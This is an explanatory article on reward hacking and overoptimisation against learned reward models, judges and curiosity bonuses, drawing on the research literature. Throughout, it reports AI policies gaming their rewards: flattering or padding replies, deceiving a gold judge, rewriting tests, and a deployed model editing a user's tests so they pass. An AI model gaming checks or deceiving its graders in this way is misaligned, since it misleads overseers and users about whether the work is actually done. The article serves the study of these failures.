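# How agents exploit learned reward models and estimates of their own internal states

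## Proxy rewards, internal signals and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task. Some procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. In chess, the reward can record who won. Much of what people want from AI systems, such as a helpful answer or a well-chosen question to a patient, has no such direct measure, so designers train on an estimate instead. The estimate may come from a second neural network that imitates human judgement, from the system's own confidence, or from readings of its internal activity. Training can raise the estimate while the thing it estimates stays the same or gets worse.

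### How a reward changes behaviour

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions or words. A language model's policy gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities. In a typical step, the training program samples several replies from the current policy (each complete attempt is a rollout), scores them, and compares each score with the average. It then nudges the network's weights so that the above-average replies become a little more probable and the below-average ones a little less. If the policy were nothing more than a list of outputs with one adjustable log-weight each, the log-weight of output y would move in proportion to

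π(y) × (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the current probability of y and r(y) is its reward.

That expression does not depend on why an output scored well. Training pushes a sound proof and a bluff that fools the scorer equally if they get the same score and start out equally likely. Because π(y) multiplies everything else, the probability of an output that the policy almost never produces barely changes at first, so an exploit has to turn up by chance before training can amplify it.

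### What stands in for the goal

Designers would like to reward the true quantity, meaning whatever they actually want more of, such as correct answers or evidence gathered. They rarely can, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), because human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and properties such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. Preferences are so noisy that in two influential projects that trained language models on human comparisons, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, according to figures collected in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022).

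Designers use a proxy reward, a score that training raises in place of the true quantity. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score each reply so that the gap between two scores predicts which one a person would pick. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the score, so a one-point gap means about a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring reply. The policy then trains against the reward model, so no person has to judge each reply. Some developers replace the human annotators with an AI judge, which costs less but introduces the judge's own blind spots.

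Human judgement is only one possible source for a proxy reward.

| Source of the score | How the number arises | What it stands for | How it can rise without the true quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of human judgement | A reward model or AI judge rates the reply | Quality of the reply | Replies become longer or more flattering |
| The agent's own belief or confidence | The program reads off the probability the agent gives an answer, or counts how often its answers agree | Correctness, or evidence gathered | The agent becomes surer with no new evidence |
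| The agent's hidden states | A probe (a small classifier) reads a property from the network's internal activity | The property itself, such as honesty | The internal activity shifts and the behaviour stays the same |
| A written rule | A program runs tests, checks a format or evaluates an equation | A correct solution | Code passes the tests and does little else |

Internal signals, such as confidence, belief and hidden-state readings, are computed from the agent itself. A separate reward model usually stays fixed during a training run, so the policy can raise its score only by writing something different. With an internal signal, one update to the agent's weights can change both its behaviour and the measurement used to reward it. For example, an agent that interviews a patient and is rewarded for its confidence in a diagnosis can earn the same reward by asking a more informative question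 or by asking the same question as before and reporting sharper probabilities afterwards.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the later, more familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

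*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the failures that Goodhart's law covers, and each has a counterpart in learned rewards.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky errors. When a noisy reward model is used to pick the best of a thousand replies, the winner tends to be one that the model overrated. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) points of real quality. With equal variances, that is half a point. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also fairly benign, since the fraction is always positive,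 and in this simple model a higher proxy still means higher quality on average. If true quality falls as the proxy rises, there must be another cause, or the errors must be distributed differently.

Extremal Goodhart is a better candidate. The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but selection pushes beyond that range and the relationship breaks. Suppose that longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The reward model extrapolates this pattern, and the policy learns to write answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies produce very long answers when a short one would have been enough. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The learned relationship may be too simple, as when a straight line fits well until the curve bends. Or the world may work differently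 past some boundary, so even a correct model of the ordinary range fails outside it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy that correlates with the goal, but the change doesn't affect the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so length and quality are correlated in the data. Padding an answer raises its length and its score without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which has no effect on what the students learned. Answer length is an example of both causal and extremal Goodhart, which differ in why length predicted quality to begin with. The two can easily occur together in one training run.

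Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has its own goal, knows about the metric and tries to influence it. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly apocryphal) colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. With learned rewards, the equivalent is a policy that anticipates its grader and writes text designed to sway the grade. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because they judged the models of 2022 too weak for such strategies, but they warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were listing manipulated judges and rewritten tests among the patterns of reward hacking in large models. It is harder to say whether such a policy has a goal of its own or has only had a useful trick reinforced, but the answer makes little difference to the reliability of the score.

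### Reward hacking, specification gaming, overoptimisation

Writers often use "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "overoptimisation" interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings. In reward hacking, the agent gets a higher proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true quantity. In specification gaming, the agent meets the letter of a written objective or check but defeats its purpose. Overoptimisation occurs when training continues past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with a lower true quantity.

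*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that designers wanted to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Learning the reward from human feedback removes the need to write such a formula, and people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to specify it. But the paper also describes a simulated hand, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, that learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked as if it were grasping. This was also reward hacking, but it exploited the human evaluator's limited view instead of a written formula.

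Researchers use these terms more loosely than these definitions do. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimisation of a reward model as a special case of specification gaming, which they also call "reward hacking". Wang and colleagues count a behaviour as reward hacking only if it degrades or bypasses the intended goal. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, defines it as pursuing a proxy suited to one distribution of behaviours in a way that makes the system do worse at the true objective outside that distribution. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

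The essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* points out the most important ambiguity, which is that people use the term both for exploiting a faulty reward during training and for cheating on a task that a user states in a prompt, which it calls task gaming. For example, a deployed model that edits a user's tests so that they pass receives no reward for it. The model may have learned to do this from a faulty training reward, but training a model on documents about reward hacking can also induce task gaming. The definition above covers only the training-time sense.

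### Training with a leash

If extremal Goodhart is the main danger, an obvious precaution is to keep the policy near the behaviour that the proxy handles well. The standard way to do this is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀. To compute it, sample outputs from π and average the value of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The result is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π concentrates on outputs that π₀ rarely produced. The training objective becomes

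J(π) = average r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is to keep outputs within the range the reward model learned to score and away from gibberish that happens to score highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of its type, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

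Korbak and colleagues stress that the penalty also prevents the policy from collapsing. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie. The model then loses its variety, and its probabilities no longer carry any information about its uncertainty. This collapse happens even if the reward is perfect, so it is a separate problem from reward hacking.

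With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short proof, which comes down to a balancing condition. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one output to another must gain nothing. That requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every output. Solving for π gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

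where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take each output's starting probability, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. An output with zero starting probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

As β grows towards infinity, every multiplier approaches 1 and the policy approaches the original. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring output approaches 1. For values in between, only differences in reward matter, because the odds of output a relative to output b are multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

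Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, training can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the algorithm approximates it badly. Practical training algorithms only approximate the target, so real runs can have both problems. A faulty proxy reward causes the first, which a better optimiser can't fix.

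### Three outputs, worked through

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A policy can produce two ordinary replies, A and B, or a rare, odd one, C.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

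Gans builds the proxy reward as 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, which is 1.0 for C, 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. Under the starting policy, the correlation between proxy reward and true quality is about 0.88, so the proxy would look reliable to anyone who validated it on a sample of ordinary outputs.

Gans calculates a mean quality of 0.743 before training and 0.4 in the limit of small β. The values in between can be calculated from the formula.

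| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (no change) | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.640 | 0.401 | 3.90 |

The odds factors explain the shape. A's proxy reward is 0.14 higher than B's, while C's is only 0.02 higher than A's. At β = 0.1, the first gap multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4, and the second multiplies the odds of C against A by 1.2. Most of the probability that moves therefore goes from B to A, which is a real improvement. By β = 0.01, B has almost no probability left, so the proxy reward can rise further only if probability moves from A to C. The factor favoring C over A is now about 7, and at β = 0.002 it is about 22,000, which far exceeds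 A's initial lead of 24.5 to 1.

True quality peaks at about 0.862, near β = 0.035, and overoptimisation starts as β falls further. Below roughly β = 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. But C's share had already nearly doubled by β = 0.1, while mean quality was still rising. Reward hacking can be well under way before mean quality falls, because real gains elsewhere offset the harm.

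Mean proxy reward and KL divergence both rise all the way down the table, so neither shows where true quality starts to fall. A sensible choice of β would avoid the decline, but finding one requires some information about true quality from outside the proxy.

Gans chose these numbers as an illustration, so they show only that a well-correlated proxy can fail in this way. How often real reward models do so has to be measured. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models trained against learned reward models.

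### Three uses for a reference signal

The outside information comes from a reference signal, a more trusted measure of the true quantity. This might be a careful human review or a verifier, a fixed procedure that checks an answer, such as evaluating an equation. If the task has a known probability structure, it might be the exact posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the possible answers given the evidence so far. Designers can use the reference signal in three ways, and Gans's three outputs show what each would do, assuming the signal measures true quality exactly.

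The most direct approach is to make the reference signal the reward. With rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, lowering β moves the policy towards A, and mean quality approaches 0.9. The mathematics stays the same because, as Fan notes, training on human preferences and training on verifiable answers share one objective and differ only in where r comes from. However, the reference signal must be available for every rollout, and because training now optimizes it directly, the policy can learn to exploit any gap between it and the true quantity. Wang and colleagues give the standard example of a checker that looks only at final answers and so also rewards lucky guesses and fabricated reasoning.

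A designer can instead keep the proxy and cap it with the reference signal, making the reward the smaller of the two. In the example, the capped rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.40. C drops from the best score to the worst, and mean quality again approaches 0.9 as β falls. Capping requires both signals to be on the same scale, and it corrects only overestimates by the proxy. If the proxy had underrated A and placed it below B, the cap would not have corrected the mistake.

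The last use of the reference signal is as an audit, in which the designers compute it on saved versions of the policy and never use it in training. Gao and colleagues track their trusted score this way while optimising a separate proxy. In the example, an audit would reveal the peak near β = 0.035 and let the designers stop there, at 0.862, somewhat below the 0.9 that the other two uses reach. But an audit can run on a small sample, which makes slow and expensive measures practical, and because the audit score plays no part in training, training can't exploit its errors. That protection weakens if the designers rely too much on the audit to choose between policies. If they keep the best of fifty runs by audit score, they are selecting on that score, and part of the winner's result will be due to luck.

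## A learned reward model tested against a stand-in for the truth

Auditing a learned reward model requires trusted scores at many points along a training run, and getting them from human raters is expensive. Gao and colleagues note that the effects are small, each preference probability takes many labels to estimate, and fitting a curve takes many such estimates. In 2022 they replaced the human raters with a model, and researchers were still copying this design in 2026.

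### The gold-model design

The reference signal in this design is a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model. It came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The proxies are smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In most runs the policy has 1.2 billion parameters.

First, the policy wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts. The gold model scored both replies in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred, with no noise added. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth for validation. They trained each proxy to predict the winners, as a developer trains a reward model on human choices. Then they optimised the policy against the proxy alone and scored the resulting replies with both models. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy's average score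 was zero.

Within the experiment, the gold score is the true quantity by definition, so any gap between it and the proxy score is an error in the proxy. The researchers can compute the gold score as often as they like.

### Two ways to apply pressure

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n independent replies to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No weights change. Setting n = 1 is the same as ordinary sampling, and a larger n searches more replies for one that the proxy scores highly.

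The KL divergence that this produces has a simple formula. Suppose a reply outscores a fraction u of everything the policy might write. Picking the best of n multiplies that reply's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected replies gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The calculation assumes that replies never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that the formula is in general an upper bound. A policy that always writes the same reply shows why: its best of ten is that same reply, so the true divergence is zero.

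For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes many small, cumulative updates to the policy's weights. They set the KL penalty to zero except when testing its effect.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning increases it much more for the same change in score. A policy can also change its wording in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either score. Gao and colleagues have said that they used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did. If the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold score.

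One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 replies, the one with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top reply's gold score was back up to 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

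### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plot the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two short formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and may differ between proxies. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d increases. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of the same name in the KL-regularised objective. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves towards replies unlike those the proxy learned from.

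The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For illustration, we can use round numbers, α = 1 and β = 0.25, rather than fitted values.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

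The top of the curve is fairly flat, so increasing the number of samples from 147 to 1,000 reduces the gain by only about 5%. The gold score returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would move to d = 4 and double in height. Someone using best-of-n with a good reward model could easily run out of computing power before overoptimising.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the height is β times d. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to that point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

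They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before extending the experiment to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy score.

### What changes the peak

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew. By the formula above, the gold score peaks later when β is smaller.

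*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the proxies were judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave a score without reasoning first. Larger judges again delayed the decline and raised the peak. But every policy ended up severely hacking its reward, and most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them.

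A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set is a weaker guide to the quality of the policy it trains than its size is. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against judges of several sizes, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model. Judges that gave only a verdict kept improving as they grew, even when larger than the policy. Judges that reasoned before the verdict were more accurate on the test set, but their policies had a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another experiment, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. The test set contained human-written stories, and a policy in training soon writes stories unlike those.

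**Amount of preference data.** Below about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons only lowered the loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but α and β followed no clear pattern.

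**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than their 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but they compared only two sizes, so the evidence is weak. Raychev and colleagues found that, under judges that reason first, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130 and a 4-billion one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end of the run. In Gao and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the larger policy had moved less far in KL divergence after the same number of steps, so it would have peaked later. The two experiments used different kinds of judge and different training algorithms, and either difference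 could explain the disagreement.

**KL penalty.** In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty. A penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. At a given distance, it also raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, but Liu and colleagues also found that a penalty failed to prevent the decline. Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings with the weakest penalty they tried. Their runs may have ended before the ratings peaked, in which case a stronger penalty would only have reduced the improvement.

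Developers can also pause training periodically, label the policy's new replies and train a new proxy. If they do this over k rounds that each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the rounds add up to a gold score of R = d(α − β log d + β log k). Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

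### The reference is also a learned model

The gold model is itself a neural network trained on a limited set of human choices. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two models, which could differ considerably from the gap between a model and human judgement. For example, the riddle reply that scored 0.55 at n = 30,000 was about a pothole, yet the gold model rated it above the correct answer, "A sponge".

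Errors that a proxy shares with the gold model are more worrying than errors only one of them makes. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies on the same GPT-3 architecture, and acknowledge that reward models tend to be correlated. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate confident-sounding replies, a policy can exploit this while its gold score keeps rising. The design also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

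Later results show that this can happen. Liu and colleagues found that some policies trained against reasoning judges earned high gold scores by deceiving the gold judge instead of answering better. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare outputs from their two kinds of training. It preferred the outputs with the higher gold ratings in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

The main reason to accept the design anyway is that experiments with people show the same rise and fall. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had human labellers compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers'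 choices. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports a similar curve for general instructions, where crowdworkers supplied both the training comparisons and the final evaluation.

So overoptimisation can be shown without the gold model. The gold model helps researchers work out what overoptimisation depends on, which takes far more measurements than most projects could pay people to make. In *AlpacaFarm*, human labels cost about $300 per thousand comparisons, compared with $12 for simulated ones.

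*AlpacaFarm* also shows that a poor choice of stand-in can hide the effect. A pool of 13 simulated annotators with added random errors reproduced the human curve, but with a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator, the policies appeared to improve for as long as training continued. Yet a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority slightly more often (68% of the time) than the simulated pool did without the added errors (65%). The researchers suspect that human inconsistency makes the reward model worse, and so easier to exploit.

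This is a little puzzling, because Gao and colleagues used labels with no noise and still saw a decline. The most likely explanation is that their proxies were smaller than the gold model, often hundreds of times smaller, and made many errors even without label noise. Whatever the cause, the point where a gold score peaks is a poor estimate of where human approval would peak. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy, especially where several gold models give the same result, as they do for reward-model size.

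The objection is much weaker for some training methods. Wang and colleagues note that when an AI judge supplies the labels, the training target is already another model's approximation of human values. The gold-model experiment then closely reproduces what developers do, and the remaining question is how good the judge is.

### The same curve without a reward model

If a separate reward model causes the trouble, a natural idea is to remove it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives do this with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranged, that formula gives

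r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant,

where β is now the penalty coefficient. Any policy therefore implies a reward function. A developer can put this expression into the usual preference formula and train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, each with seven penalty strengths. As a stand-in for the truth, they used GPT-4 to compare each summary with the one in the dataset.

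For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so these results are not a reason to prefer the logarithmic form.

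The cause can't be quite the same as before, because the policy never searches for replies that a separate model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to what the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose there are three possible replies, the starting policy makes the first two equally likely, and the dataset holds two conflicting judgements, one preferring the first reply to the second and one the reverse. DPO's loss is then at its lowest whenever the first two replies are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by splitting its probability evenly between them, but also by putting nearly all of it on the third reply, which no annotator saw, and splitting the rest evenly. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible replies, so they leave much more undetermined. When Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods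 moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

### How preference data limits the achievable reward

Gao and colleagues left open how the amount of preference data affects the best achievable gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer from a deliberately simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by at most K nats. The gain in true reward over the starting policy is then at most

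σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. A policy that starts with no information about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K) by moving K nats. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so at best the policy picks the response with the highest reward among those 2pM. The largest of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of √2 of the bound when K and pM are large.

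The bound rises very slowly with data. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and a large KL budget, the gain is at most 3.9 with 100,000 comparisons and 4.45 with a million. The result also suggests setting the KL budget K to about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the data therefore raises the suggested budget by only about 0.7 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling n.

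Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M explained 57.1%, so both are clearly wrong. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from the predicted √(log M). With the larger proxies, the results did favour √(log M) when the labels had no noise. Slow growth is therefore well established in this setting, but the evidence for the exact square root is weaker. The pattern also held when noise flipped about a third of the labels, although the fit was looser.

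Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work, along with training that updates the policy's weights. Their theory also explains the limit on true reward better than it explains the decline. The proxy in their proof gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response that appears in no comparison gets the average. Optimising this proxy harder can stop raising the expected true reward, but can't lower it. A trained reward model, by contrast, may give a very high score to a kind of response it has never seen.

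## Curiosity: rewards for surprise and for changed beliefs

Curiosity rewards come from the agent's own model of its surroundings, which keeps learning during training. Designers mostly use them when the external reward is too rare to learn from.

### Why pay an agent to explore

If every attempt scores zero, training has no successful behavior to reinforce. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) shows this problem in a nine-room 3D maze. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial.

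The usual remedy is to train on a sum,

r = e + i,

where e is the outside reward and i is a bonus for exploring, often called an intrinsic reward. In a small environment, the bonus can simply shrink with the number of visits to a state, for example as 1/√n after n visits. This doesn't work with camera images, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Prediction error is a common substitute. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and the bonus measures how wrong the prediction was:

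i = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a).

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, and φ converts an image into a shorter list of features. This quantity is the surprisal of x′. If the model predicts a normal distribution with fixed variance, maximising the surprisal is equivalent to maximising the squared error ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖², where f is the model's prediction.

Because the model trains on everything the agent sees, familiar places become predictable, the bonus there shrinks, and the agent moves on to other places. Prediction error is a proxy reward for how much the agent learns about its environment. In the maze, agents with the bonus typically came to reach the goal every time.

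Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. Their best-performing version scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, even though it wasn't trained on points. In *Breakout*, breaking bricks creates new patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to stay alive. Game designers tend to put points where players will find something new, which probably explains part of the result. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

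### The noisy TV

Prediction error has several causes, and only some of them mean there is something to learn. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list four: too little data, randomness in the environment, a model that lacks the capacity or information it needs, and a failure of the training algorithm. An exploration bonus should respond to the lack of data, but a bonus based on prediction error increases with any of the four.

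A perfect model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of ½, so each flip still carries one bit of surprisal. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore gets as much reward from the millionth flip as from the first. A new corridor might give it five bits on the first visit, but soon gives almost nothing. Over a long enough run, an agent that maximises surprisal should watch coin flips, or better still a television showing static, which has far more entropy per frame. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

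The noisy-TV problem was a familiar thought experiment by 2018. Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed it in their game experiments. To show it, they added a TV to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. The TV drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes TV-watching as reward hacking. Agents can also exploit errors in a learned world model, but watching the TV earns them the full bonus even if the model has no errors.

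### Attempts at a repair

One approach is to change what the model predicts. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trains the features φ on a separate task, working out which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. Features learned this way tend to leave out anything the agent can't influence, such as static on a distant screen. But an agent with a remote control can influence the static, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this is why the method failed in the 2018 maze. Better features improve the representation, as *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out, but the reward is still prediction error.

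Random network distillation (RND) removes the randomness from the prediction task. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The right answer depends only on the observation, so the error should measure unfamiliarity. With this error as a bonus, Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. However, every frame of static is an unfamiliar observation. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy-TV room as an agent trained to reach a specified goal.

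Another method rewards improvement in the agent's predictive model, known as learning progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, the same year as his version of the raw-error reward. The bonus is the model's error on a transition before a training update minus its error on the same transition afterwards. No model can learn to predict static, so static should earn little. However, the difference is very noisy, and training on one frame of static can lower the error on that frame without lowering it on the next.

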